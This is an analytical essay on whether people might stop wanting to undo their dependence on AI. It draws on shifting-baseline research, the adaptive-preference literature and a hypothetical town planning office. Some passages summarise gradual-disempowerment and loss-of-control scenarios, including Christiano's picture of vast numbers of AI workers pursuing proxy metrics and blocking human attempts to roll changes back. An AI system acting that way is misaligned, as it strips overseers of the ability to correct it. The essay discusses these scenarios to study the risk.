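# Adaptive preferences, shifting baselines and the will to undo dependence on AI

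## What would it mean to stop wanting to undo dependence on AI?

A person or an institution depends on AI when they could stop handing work to AI systems only with great difficulty, or not at all. Dependence grows out of delegation, which means giving an AI system a task or a decision that a person would otherwise have done or made. Much delegation doesn't lead to dependence. For example, a secretary who lets a chatbot write up this week's minutes can still write next week's herself. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), a mathematical model of how people take up AI, attributes part of the difficulty of stopping to the user's loss of skill. This loss burdens users when they stop using AI, not when they start, and the burden grows the longer they have used it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out another difficulty for organisations,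 which may keep the legal authority and the physical access to switch a system off and still lack a workable alternative to it.

Many of the best-known scenarios of AI catastrophe involve machines suddenly seizing control. Slower harm seems easier to live with because it leaves time for correction, but this assumes that people will still want to correct it. A more pessimistic argument holds that they may not, because each generation treats the level of delegation it starts with as normal and people's preferences adapt to what is available. A loss could then be plainly visible without anyone considering it a loss.

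### The four steps of correction

People correct a slow harm only if they notice the change, judge it harmful, want it undone, and are able to undo it. If a tannery has turned a town's river brown over thirty years, somebody has to realize that the water used to be clear, think that brown water is worse, prefer clear water to the money the tannery brings in, and have some way to make the tannery stop.

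The pessimistic claim about AI concerns whether people judge their dependence to be a problem and want to undo it. This is easy to confuse with two more familiar problems. One is ignorance, where people don't know what has changed, and information cures it. The other is powerlessness, where people know and mind but lack the money, skill or authority to act. More information or resources wouldn't help a town that has read the figures and has the budget but sees nothing wrong.

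A person can also think a dependence is regrettable without wanting to undo it. A driver who can no longer read a map, for example, may think this is a pity and still not want to give up satellite navigation.

People judge whether things have become better or worse by comparing them with a baseline, which is a past state or one they assume is normal. The baseline can shift along with the thing it is meant to measure, so that a large cumulative change looks small. The marine biologist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that this had happened to fisheries scientists. A shifting baseline can stop people from noticing a change as well as from minding it. An archive or a long graph will often help them notice the change, but it won't make them mind it.

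People may stop wanting to undo their dependence on AI because their preferences have adapted to it. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes in response to the options they have, often without being aware of it. The philosopher Jon Elster and the economist Amartya Sen wrote the classic discussions. Endorsement, by contrast, is approval of a state that would survive the person learning how the approval arose and what they gave up. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from telling the two apart, since someone who has adapted to a machine and someone who endorses it will both tick "satisfied" on a survey.

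*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai et al., 2026) uses the term "preference inversion" for an extreme case in which a person prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it to the required standard unaided, and discounts or denies the loss. All three conditions must hold. On this account, someone who knows they have forgotten long division and considers the calculator a fair trade is delegating rationally. The claim about lost will covers more cases than preference inversion because it doesn't require a loss of ability. For example, a town could employ capable planners and no longer want them to plan.

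The claim also doesn't imply that relying on a machine is bad in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, takes the same view of deference, arguing that it becomes a problem when it leads, for example, to a distorted picture of reality or to inauthentic value judgments.

### Where the worry arises

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the slow scenario its name. In this scenario, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any sudden takeover.

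They start from the claim that these systems serve people tolerably well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer the systems partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly by being needed. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century and consumer spending runs at around 70%, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a clerk can use discretion or refuse an order. Cultures need people to carry them on, and practices that ruined those people tended to disappear with them. If AI does the work, administration and storytelling more cheaply, these systems stop needing people, and people lose much of their influence over them. This can happen without anyone planning it, because firms and states that hold back lose ground to those that don't.

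Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans would "not necessarily" notice and put a stop to this, mostly because of who holds power. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on shaping law and public opinion, which brings them more profit, and a state that lives on taxes from AI has less reason to listen to its citizens. Of the four steps, this mainly affects people's ability to act, though the shaping of opinion also puts some pressure on their judgement.

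Kulveit and colleagues raise preferences less prominently, in a footnote to their discussion of culture. They grant there that culture "not only reflects human preferences but actively shapes them", and add that one can still analyse how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. In their conclusion, they warn that the process they describe may subvert the usual means of changing course and cause harms that people can't easily recognise in advance. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes much further and argues that cultural change of this kind keeps people from noticing it.

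Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. If institutions run by AI drift and people's wants drift with them, the institutions still satisfy those wants as well as they ever did, so by this definition nothing has gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues also concede that many of these systems have no external reference point for measuring alignment. Calling the drift a harm therefore requires a standard that doesn't change with people's wants. Welfare, the candidate in the footnote, is contested.

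Six years earlier, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), had described a related scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure, such as the number of reported crimes or a person's reported satisfaction with life, but does much less for what those numbers stand in for, such as safety or a good life. In his scenario, people notice the gap and fix the measures for a while. Eventually, fixing them becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand that task over to AI as well.

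Christiano thinks there may be no single point when people agree that things have gone badly wrong. In his scenario, the wider public has a vague sense that something is wrong, and there may be badly aimed populist pushes for reform. Intellectual elites are unsure whether the situation is good or bad, partly because people really are getting richer. Some states slow down and fall behind economically and militarily.

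People in this world are still discontented. They notice what is happening, though less clearly, they struggle to judge it because it is ambiguous, and they keep a fair amount of desire for change that they can't act on. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano put more emphasis on powerlessness. He said that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other options and the system could stop them. They could not roll the changes back, because almost all of the "people" doing anything, by which he meant the AI workers, would not want them to. In the claim about lost will, the humans are the ones who don't want to go back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a useful way to describe the difference. It defines control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset goals, and says people can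 lose that as well as the capacity to achieve the goals they have.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman doubted that the slow stage would last. He wrote that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to make better-aligned AI and will largely reverse things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they have lost the power to reverse such things, the situation will progress to a near-total loss of control. Christiano had already granted there that the stage could look pretty brief to an onlooker.

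Shulman considers people keeping or losing the power to undo their dependence on AI, but not the case in which they keep it and never use it. His optimism is a reasonable default, since people generally fix what bothers them when they can, but it assumes the same things will keep bothering them. The point about brevity limits the pessimists' argument more seriously. If the slow stage lasts only a year or so, no generation will grow up during it, and only people's forgetting of their own earlier experience could do any damage. The claim matters most if change is gradual enough for people to be born into it.

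### The planning office

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of risks from AI, uses "enfeeblement" to mean the erosion of human abilities through overdependence, and describes each act of delegation as seeming rational in isolation. A town planning office is an ordinary example of how this might happen, and some of what follows has already taken place.

In a hypothetical town, eight planning officers decide whether people may extend a kitchen or convert a loft. An officer reads the drawings, walks round the site, listens to the neighbours, writes a report and signs a permit. This takes about eight weeks. Residents complain about the wait, but they know who to ring when they disagree with a decision.

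At first, the council's officers still make every permit decision, and an AI system only writes it up. All four steps of correction work. If the drafts are vague about drainage, the officers notice, dislike it, want the old wording back, and can restore it within days, because they all wrote permits by hand last year.

Next, the system checks each application against the local plan and recommends approval or refusal, and an officer signs off. England is roughly at this stage. According to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*, Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils are testing a prototype that sorts and summarises householder applications and gives officers an initial assessment. A qualified officer must review and approve every assessment. The government hopes to cut the average case from eight weeks to four. Larter and Thacker (2026),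 in Google DeepMind's announcement *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, say that the company's tool PlanAssist cuts assessment times for householder applications by up to 58%.

In the imagined town, ability weakens first. Officers stop visiting sites because the file arrives complete, and new recruits learn to check assessments but never make one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people may lose the ability to do a task or to judge it accurately, and that unchecked delegation threatens the apprenticeship through which juniors learn. The older officers can still notice and judge the change, and some of them think the office has become worse at odd cases, like the corner plot that floods. They would like the visits back, but most residents, whose wait has halved, would not. Going back would take a year or two of retraining.

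Finally the council lets the system decide. It doesn't replace officers who retire, and eventually only three people remain to handle appeals. Twenty years later, none of the three has ever assessed an application from scratch, and half the residents have moved in since the change. A councillor finds the old files and proposes bringing the officers back. She can show exactly what changed, so the council is still able to notice the change. Her colleagues read the files and see a slow procedure in which the result depended on which officer picked up the case. They compare this year's service with last year's, or with the next town's, and find it acceptable. They don't think the change was harmful, and they don't want to undo it. The council could still take the power back with a simple vote, though it would have trouble using it.

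In that ending, the town has lost both the will and the ability to go back. Suppose the council had paid all along to keep eight trained officers in practice. Going back would be easy, but the motion still fails. This is the pure form of the claim, because the town has lost only the will. The residents would instead be powerless if they detested the system but nobody could run the office without it, and ignorant if the council had never told anyone who or what was deciding.

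The councillors may be right. The Journal's *AI could be the tool to get our inefficient planning system*, an essay about Ireland, makes much the same case today, without twenty years of habit behind it. It argues that leaving decisions to officials' judgement produces inconsistency and reduces public confidence in the system, and that powerful voices would find a computer harder to sway. A well-informed person could believe that. The essay also proposes training the system on previous decisions so that it learns to tell good outcomes from bad. After twenty years in the imagined town, most of those decisions would be the system's own. If the council kept retraining it on them, the software's baseline would shift along with the residents'.

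### What would make the claim false

If the claim is right, people who have lived with a high level of delegation to AI should judge its losses less harshly, and have less desire to reverse it, than people who have not. This should hold even when both groups know the same facts and would find it equally hard to go back.

The claim fails if newcomers who read the old planning files call the change a loss as readily as the retired officers do. Some heavy users of AI today do mind their dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see dependence on AI, dependent participants reported that their abilities were atrophying and that their confidence had suffered. This is evidence against any version of the claim in which dependence quickly dulls the sense of loss. It is weaker evidence about later cohorts, since these participants are presumably old enough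 to remember working without a chatbot.

The claim also fails if people keep limiting what they delegate to AI and those limits don't change over time. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked each participant about tasks in nine domains of life and found that the same person's willingness to delegate changed with the task. Trust in AI was lowest for mental health and emotional support. People evidently don't accept every use of AI available to them. But a single survey can't show whether their limits are fixed or loosen gradually, a little behind current practice, and only gradual loosening would support the claim.

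Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that only makes things worse. Real societies argue, organise and push back, sometimes because people feel under pressure, and Jedlička expects this to redirect or even reverse the course of AI. This seems right as an objection to inevitability. But the claim here is about the people who come after a technology has arrived, so conflict during its arrival is only weak evidence against it. Better evidence would come from societies that gave up a technology they had long taken for granted, when they could just as easily have kept it.

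The claim could also be false because the approval might be endorsement, which is the hardest possibility to test. If the councillors would still vote the motion down after learning how their tastes had formed and what the town gave up, then judging and wanting haven't broken down, and the town has decided that it prefers the new arrangement. Satisfaction scores can't establish this, and neither can low rates of quitting, because people who are trapped or have merely adapted also stay.

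## How do people come to take a changed state as normal, and how fast?

The idea of a shifting baseline comes from fisheries science, where Pauly (1995) described it in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Fisheries scientists take the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses from there. By the time they retire, the stocks have shrunk, and their successors measure losses from this smaller baseline.

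If a fish stock of 100,000 tonnes shrinks by 30% during each working life, three scientists in a row will each report a loss of 30%, which sounds serious but survivable. After the third career, about 34,000 tonnes remain, a loss of about two-thirds. Each scientist measured correctly, but compared the stock with its size at the start of their own career.

Pauly's remedy, hinted at in his title, was for fisheries science to find a use for anecdotes about old catches. They are poor data by a scientist's usual standards, but they can go back further than anyone's career.

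The psychologist Peter Kahn made a similar argument about childhood and called the result environmental generational amnesia. In the 1990s he and Batya Friedman interviewed children in Houston, which had badly polluted air. Many could explain what air pollution was, but far fewer thought Houston had it, because they had never breathed cleaner air to compare theirs with.

Pauly's and Kahn's explanations both depend on new people arriving after a change, whereas Jared Diamond's "creeping normality", from his 2005 book *Collapse*, depends on the change being slow. People accept a change made in many small steps that they would have refused if it had come all at once. Diamond used the idea to explain how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last trees. In his account, the forest had dwindled over decades, so no single felling stood out. Archaeologists have since disputed his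 history of the island, but the mechanism is plausible even if that history is wrong.

### Forgetting and never having known

People who never saw the old state and people who have got used to the new one may give the same answers in a survey. *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes generational amnesia, in which younger people never knew the earlier state, from personal amnesia, in which a person forgets what used to be normal or updates their idea of it.

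Papworth and colleagues also set conditions for claiming to have found either kind of amnesia. Something must really have changed, and people's perceptions must fit an independent record of the change. If older or more experienced people describe the past differently from younger people, generational amnesia may be the cause. If age and experience make no difference, and people believe that things were always as they are now, personal amnesia is more likely. The record matters because old people can be wrong too. A retired fisherman may exaggerate the size of the cod he used to catch out of nostalgia, and a researcher without catch data could wrongly conclude that young fishermen don't know how big cod used to be.

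Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) looked for the generational pattern by surveying 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Compared with young fishers, old fishers named five times as many species that had once been abundant but no longer were, and four times as many fishing sites that had stopped being productive. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs.

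Some of this difference would appear even if everyone knew exactly what the past was like. Someone who has fished for forty years has had more chances to land a record catch, and more time to watch a species decline, than someone who has fished for five. So the counts don't prove that young fishers have the wrong baseline. A better clue is that few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, or that sites near the shore had ever been productive, even though people who remembered those times were still around to tell them.

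Surveys elsewhere found similar patterns, though not always strong ones. In *Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, novices named an average of 2.5 depleted commercial species, experienced fishers 3.7 and veterans 5.4, but years of experience accounted for only about 17% of the variation. In Cabo Verde, researchers interviewed more than 150 fishers and fishmongers. According to Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024), fishers aged 50 or over remembered a median catch of 200 kilograms on their best day, and age groups differed markedly. The researchers did the interviews partly because the official catch data came from one beach, which makes the memories more valuable but also harder to check in the way Papworth and colleagues require.

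A case from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil comes closest to the worry about AI. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73% of the older beach-seine fishers, who haul their nets in from the shore, recognised one species of shark as overexploited. Beginners could see that there were hardly any of these sharks, but they believed the species was naturally rare in the region, so they saw nothing to put right.

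Not all the evidence supports Pauly. *Forgotten whales, fading codfish* reports that lobster fishers in the Gulf of Maine dated the sea's "natural" state to an average of ten years before they started fishing. Presumably older colleagues had told them about it. If so, a baseline can outlive the people who first held it, at least for a while.

Professionals may be even more resistant. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a study of environmental managers, found that experience had no significant effect on what they took to be the current, maximum or target abundance of a species. Any effect that a larger sample might have detected would have been too small to matter much in practice. The reason might be that managers often work with survey figures, so there is some reason to think that when people consult a fixed record, their baselines don't shift in the way Pauly feared.

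In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), including Papworth, came closer to meeting the 2009 conditions than the fishing surveys did. They used online questionnaires to ask the British public about long-term change in ten bird species. Participants ranked the birds by abundance, both at present and when they were 18, and the researchers compared the answers with biological data. People of all ages saw the present in much the same way but differed about the past. Older participants' memories were closer to the data, although they had to remember further back. Only a few people showed personal amnesia, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020).

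This result counts against worries about AI in the near future. If adults mostly remember how things used to be, the will to undo a change should last until a new generation has grown up with it, which takes decades.

### Two to eight years

Weather allows a test on a shorter timescale. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion geotagged tweets, posted by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the tweets about weather and measured how far the temperature departed from the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990.

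Some counties had warmed since the 1980s and others had cooled, and the change differed by season, so the researchers could test whether people commented less on an unusually cold week where several recent years had been cold. They controlled for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users, and ordinary differences between places and seasons.

Unusual cold in a cold season got people talking at first, but it drew no extra comment in counties where the same departure from usual temperatures had recurred for more than five years in a row. Unusual heat in hot, humid weather seemed to lose its novelty even faster, although the estimates for heat were less precise. People treated the weather of two to eight years earlier as normal.

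Moore and colleagues turned this into a formula. In year y, the temperature that feels normal for a given county and week is

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8),

where T is the temperature in the year shown and the weights w add up to one. Each weight reflects how strongly the weather of that earlier year cancelled people's reaction to the present. Years two to four counted for a good deal. When the researchers applied the formula to climate projections for a high-emissions future, the United States warmed enormously compared with 1981–2010 and hardly at all compared with the moving baseline. In about a quarter of the years, people would find the weather cooler than they expected.

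People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for instance by buying heaters, so that the cold no longer bothered them. Or the cold might have bothered them as much as ever but no longer seemed worth mentioning. To find out which, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of tweets that didn't mention weather. Extreme temperatures still made the mood worse after five to ten years of continuous exposure, so people had stopped remarking on temperatures that still bothered them.

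Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the apocryphal frog that stays in slowly heating water. If the same happens with AI, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody is worse off. But the study supports only part of the pessimistic claim. People's mood didn't adjust, so the study doesn't show people coming to like what they have. The researchers also didn't ask whether people considered the weather a problem or wanted something done about it. They found that belief in climate change correlated with warming relative to the recent baseline, but they treat this result as preliminary. They followed counties rather than individuals, so part of the adjustment may come from people moving house. They also warn that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures.

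The bird survey and the tweets seem to disagree about personal amnesia because they measured different things. Jones and colleagues asked people to recall the past, while Moore and colleagues looked at what people mentioned unprompted. A woman in Minnesota could accurately describe the winters of her youth and still compare this January only with the last few. Personal amnesia covers both forgetting what used to be normal and updating one's sense of what is normal, and the evidence for updating is much stronger.

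### When problems become rarer, or more common

What people remark on can change without changing what they count as a problem. Laboratory experiments have tested the latter more directly, and the best-known ones seem at first to contradict the pessimists.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students a series of 1,000 dots in shades from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range fell in stages from 50% to 6% for half the students. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The same happened when the drop was abrupt, when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered ten dollars to each of the five most consistent participants, though the estimated effect was smaller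 with the offer of money than in the other conditions.

The results were similar for faces and ethics. As threatening faces became rare, participants started to see more neutral faces as threatening. Participants acting as an ethics board started to reject ambiguous research proposals they would have approved before, as clearly unethical ones became rare.

If people judge social problems like this, they become harder to satisfy as things improve, and a society that had fixed most of its troubles would keep finding new ones. This is a fair objection to the view that people will put up with anything as long as it comes slowly.

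The worry about AI, though, concerns a possible harm that becomes more common. Levari and colleagues tested an increase once, in an experiment where 22 students judged whether dots were blue. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, participants became less likely to call an in-between dot blue. The experiments therefore fit the idea of a shifting baseline rather well. People seem to judge each case against recent ones, and their standard moves in the same direction as those cases.

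A study of 22 students looking at dots can't establish that the same holds for dependence on AI, though a pessimist might suspect it does. The researchers didn't repeat the reversed version with faces or research proposals. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) also point to a large body of work, mostly on visual search, in which people behave in the opposite way, so the direction of the effect evidently depends on the task. When people scan for a rare target, they become more reluctant to say that an ambiguous item is one, and they miss more targets.

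If the dots turned out to be a good guide, residents who used to put up with eight-week waits would begin to complain about five, because long waits become rare once the system takes over. As decisions that no human has properly considered become common, only the most outrageous would still count as a scandal. The old faults would look bigger and the new ones smaller, making it less attractive to bring the officers back.

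### A simple model of the moving baseline

A little arithmetic shows how speed matters. Let D be the number of planning applications in every hundred that the AI system decides, and let B be the number that people regard as normal. The perceived gap, G, is D minus B. Each year the baseline closes a fraction λ of the gap, and meanwhile delegation rises by g points. Next year's gap is therefore

G(next year) = (1 − λ) × G(this year) + g.

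The gap, G, grows until the baseline rises as fast as delegation does. At that point λG = g, so the gap settles at g/λ.

Suppose that delegation rises by 4 points a year and the baseline closes a quarter of the gap between them each year. The gap then settles at 4/0.25, or 16 points, so people who would object only at 20 never do. The table compares this town with one where the council hands over the same 60 applications in every hundred overnight.

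| Years since the start | Gradual: decided by AI | Gradual: feels normal | Gradual: perceived gap | Sudden: perceived gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 45 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 7 | 34 |
| 3 | 32 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 36 | 25 | 11 | 19 |
| 10 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| 15 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 1 |

After 15 years, the system decides 80 of every 100 applications in both towns. In the gradual town, the alarm never sounded. In the other town it sounded at once, and the gap took about four years to fall below 20. A shock therefore gives people a limited time to act. If the council spends those years on a consultation, the residents may have lost interest by the time it reports.

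The model also implies that people never notice a steady rise in delegation if it is slow enough. With the alarm at 20 and λ at 0.25, that means any rise of less than 5 points a year. A rise of 6 points a year sets off the alarm in the seventh year, after delegation has risen 42 points. A rise of 10 points a year sets it off in the third year, after 30 points. People therefore notice a faster change sooner and after a smaller total increase.

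A λ of 0.25 is about right for weather. It implies that the experience making up the baseline is on average four years old. In Moore and colleagues' formula, the average would be five years if all the years from two to eight counted equally, and the extra weight on more recent years probably lowers it somewhat. Delegation may be different because, unlike the temperature, using a chatbot is often a choice, and people may remember why they made it.

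Reliance on AI may also grow without a steady rise in the number of tasks people use it for. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses the term "delegation drift" for a pattern in which people turn to AI earlier each time, until they consult it before thinking for themselves. A count of how many people use AI would not show this change.

The model's biggest assumption is that people react only to the gap between current conditions and their baseline. They may also react to how bad conditions are. For example, a family may be furious when a system rejects their obviously sensible loft conversion, whatever it decided for their neighbours last year. Moore and colleagues' results on mood suggest that harm can keep making people feel worse after it stops surprising them. If enough people identify the cause, they can object even when conditions match their baseline.

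### Making a slow change look sudden

If people object more readily to sudden changes than to slow ones, it might help to present a slow change so that it looks sudden. Liu and colleagues tried this with climate data in a series of experiments published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

In the manuscript *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues describe an experiment in which 799 participants read about Townsville, an invented town with cold winters and skating on the lake. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trends were equally strong. On a ten-point scale, people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for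 those who saw temperatures.

The lake data still produced higher ratings when the researchers drew the trend line on the temperature graph for another group, so difficulty spotting a trend in scattered temperatures does not seem to fully explain the difference. A further experiment with 398 people suggested that the lake data got higher ratings because more people saw a sudden change in it. The researchers had generated both datasets at a constant rate of change, but 73% of those shown the lake graph said it contained a point of marked change, against 56% of those shown the temperature graph.

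Liu and colleagues then built a statistical model to estimate where an abrupt change was most likely in a series, and it tended to make the same mistake. Temperatures go up and down from year to year, so a slow drift can look like ordinary variation. But a lake either freezes or doesn't, so a run of mostly frozen winters followed by a run of mostly open ones looks like two different climates, even if the odds of freezing fell by the same small amount every year.

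This is some evidence against the idea that a long graph helps people notice a loss but can't make them mind it. Participants shown the trend line could see that winters had warmed, and those shown the lake data still rated the town as harder hit. But the difference was less than a point out of ten, and most participants presumably already thought climate change was bad. Residents who had no objection to AI deciding planning cases might look at a graph showing the year of the last human decision, see the break, and feel quite happy about it.

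The method is also uncomfortable, because it uses accurate records of frozen and unfrozen winters to make people see an abrupt break that isn't real. The manuscript calls the sudden shift an "illusion", while the published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), says the approach maintains scientific accuracy. Both descriptions are defensible. A council could use the same method by publishing, for every year, whether its officers had been able to decide a test case without the system. This would be honest as long as nobody claimed that the ability had vanished overnight.

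### How quickly the people who remember leave

The model so far represents the town as one person who gradually gets used to things. But memory of an earlier practice also disappears from a workplace when the people who worked that way leave. If newcomers replace 15% of a workforce each year, the share with no memory of the earlier practice after t years is 1 − 0.85ᵗ, which is 56% after five years and 80% after ten.

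These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to leave and that no newcomer learned the old practice elsewhere. But new recruits often leave soonest, so a core of veterans can last longer than the formula implies. And in the first years after a change, most experienced recruits will have done the work by hand in another office. For a whole profession, where people leave only after a career of about thirty years, 3% a year is a more realistic rate. After five years at that rate, only 14% have no memory of the earlier practice, and after ten years, 26%.

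The same model can compare turnover with personal updating. Suppose that delegation again rises by 4 points a year and that nobody updates their baseline, but each newcomer takes the level of delegation on arrival as normal, as Pauly's scientists did with fish. With no turnover, the average gap would reach 20 points in the fifth year. Turnover of 3% delays this only to the sixth year, and turnover of 15% delays it to the ninth, when delegation has risen by 36 points. If there is no turnover but people close a quarter of the gap each year by updating their baselines, the average gap never reaches 20 points.

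For a technology that changes within years, personal amnesia is the more urgent worry, mainly in the form of updating. Generational amnesia in Pauly's sense is too slow to have much effect in the first decade, except in workplaces with high turnover, such as call centres. It becomes important later, when people enter a profession that was already using AI before they began training.

The slower kind may be harder to reverse, though. An officer who has merely stopped comparing today's work with the old way can still describe the old way when asked, as the older participants in the bird survey could. After ten years at 15% turnover, only one officer in five would have any experience of the old way.

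## How do preferences adjust to the options people have?

A shifting baseline changes what people compare the present with. People's preferences can also change, even when they remember the past well. The standard example is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them.

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) used the fable of the fox and the grapes against a form of utilitarianism that judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. He asked in the title chapter why wants should settle what is just if people tend to adjust them to what they can get. Suppose somebody has to decide whether the fox should have any grapes. The fox doesn't want them, so on a utilitarian count he loses nothing by going without. But he thinks they are sour only because he expected never to get them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

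The philosopher Richard Holton, in a preface to a later edition of Elster's book, distinguishes two objections to judging policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. First, if people came to want whatever they got, every policy would satisfy them, and a utilitarian would have no reason to choose one over another. Second, the guidance that wants give may be wrong, since the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he copes without them. Both objections also apply to the definition of alignment in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because it too rests on satisfying wants.

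### Adaptation and character planning

Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person holds it because of what they believe is out of reach, rather than because of the merits of what they can have. The person doesn't notice the change, which Elster describes as a "purely causal process" that takes place "behind the back of the agent concerned" (quoted in Colburn 2011, *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*).

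Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people know that an option is closed and deliberately reshape their wants to fit. A violinist who injures her hand might decide to put her ambition into conducting and work at caring about it. Another violinist with the same injury might find within a year that orchestras bore him, and angrily deny that the injury had anything to do with it. Both have stopped wanting to play, but only the second has adapted in Elster's sense.

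Elster noticed two typical differences between adaptation and character planning. In adaptation, people tend to give up more than their situation requires, as the second violinist does if he stops listening to music as well. Adaptation also usually makes people think less of what they can't have, while character planning makes them value what they can have more. These differences are only symptoms, and Colburn finds Elster's attempts at an exact distinction unsatisfactory. Colburn argues instead that the fault lies in influences that work only while they stay hidden from the person.

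Character planning has its own limits. In his preface, Elster admits that he was too enthusiastic in his earlier work about people choosing their own characters, and he calls it hubris to think one can be master of one's soul. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep usually stays awake, and a planning officer who resolves to accept the new software may have similar trouble.

The fable doesn't fit AI well at first, because the fox is missing an option, whereas a new AI system adds one. An officer who can write her own reports whenever she likes has no unattainable option to devalue. Elster's process can begin only once it has become hard to return to the old way, because the officers have lost their skills or the council has closed their posts. If it happens at all, it probably happens late, after people have become dependent for other reasons.

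### Deprivation and flourishing

Amartya Sen applied the problem of adaptive preferences to poverty. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his remark that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still score highly on happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen concluded that neither happiness nor satisfied desire is a good measure of how well a life is going. His alternative, the capability approach, looks at what people are really able to do and be. He also described a broader process than Elster did, because he thought that what seems feasible affects what people "dare to desire" in the first place.

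Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of capabilities that she thinks everyone should have. On her account, as Robeyns summarises it, people have adaptive preferences when they don't want something on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their wants. Nussbaum therefore considers both what people want and how they came to want it, while Elster considers only how a preference arose.

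Measuring capabilities doesn't remove the problem. Robeyns points out that if a group chooses which capabilities matter, it may leave out the ones it has learned to think are impossible. And if a person turns down something she could have had, an observer who respects her choices will record a free decision. Suppose the imagined town let any resident ask for a human planning officer. An auditor would report that everybody had access to one, even if nobody had thought to ask in twenty years.

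Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, revised the idea by defining it in terms of flourishing. On her definition, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in good ones. A malnourished woman who believes she should eat only what her husband leaves might meet all three criteria. Khader keeps "basic flourishing" vague on purpose, because people from different cultures agree more about the basics than about a complete account of the good life.

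Khader doesn't conclude that such a woman lacks autonomy. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants public institutions to intervene in ways that respect oppressed people's agency and serve their own deeply held desires to flourish. In practice, an aid worker who suspects an adaptive preference would first talk with the people concerned about how it affects their lives, then look with them for a way to change things.

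She also warns of three mistakes that outsiders make, all of which are easy to make about AI. They may mistake an external obstacle for a psychological one, as with a resident who never appeals against the software because she works two jobs. They may overlook a trade-off, as with a nurse who lets AI write her notes so that she can spend longer with patients. Or they may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar form, as a fifty-year-old might when writing about how teenagers use chatbots.

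Most dependence on AI doesn't count as an adaptive preference on Khader's definition. It is hard to argue that anyone's basic flourishing depends on who approves loft conversions, so the councillors who are happy with the software fail the first condition. Someone whose only confidant is a chatbot is a more plausible case. On Elster's account, by contrast, the councillors' preference could count as adaptive however low the stakes were. The phrase "adaptive preference" gets much of its moral force from cases of hunger and oppression, so a critic of AI who uses it should say which account they mean.

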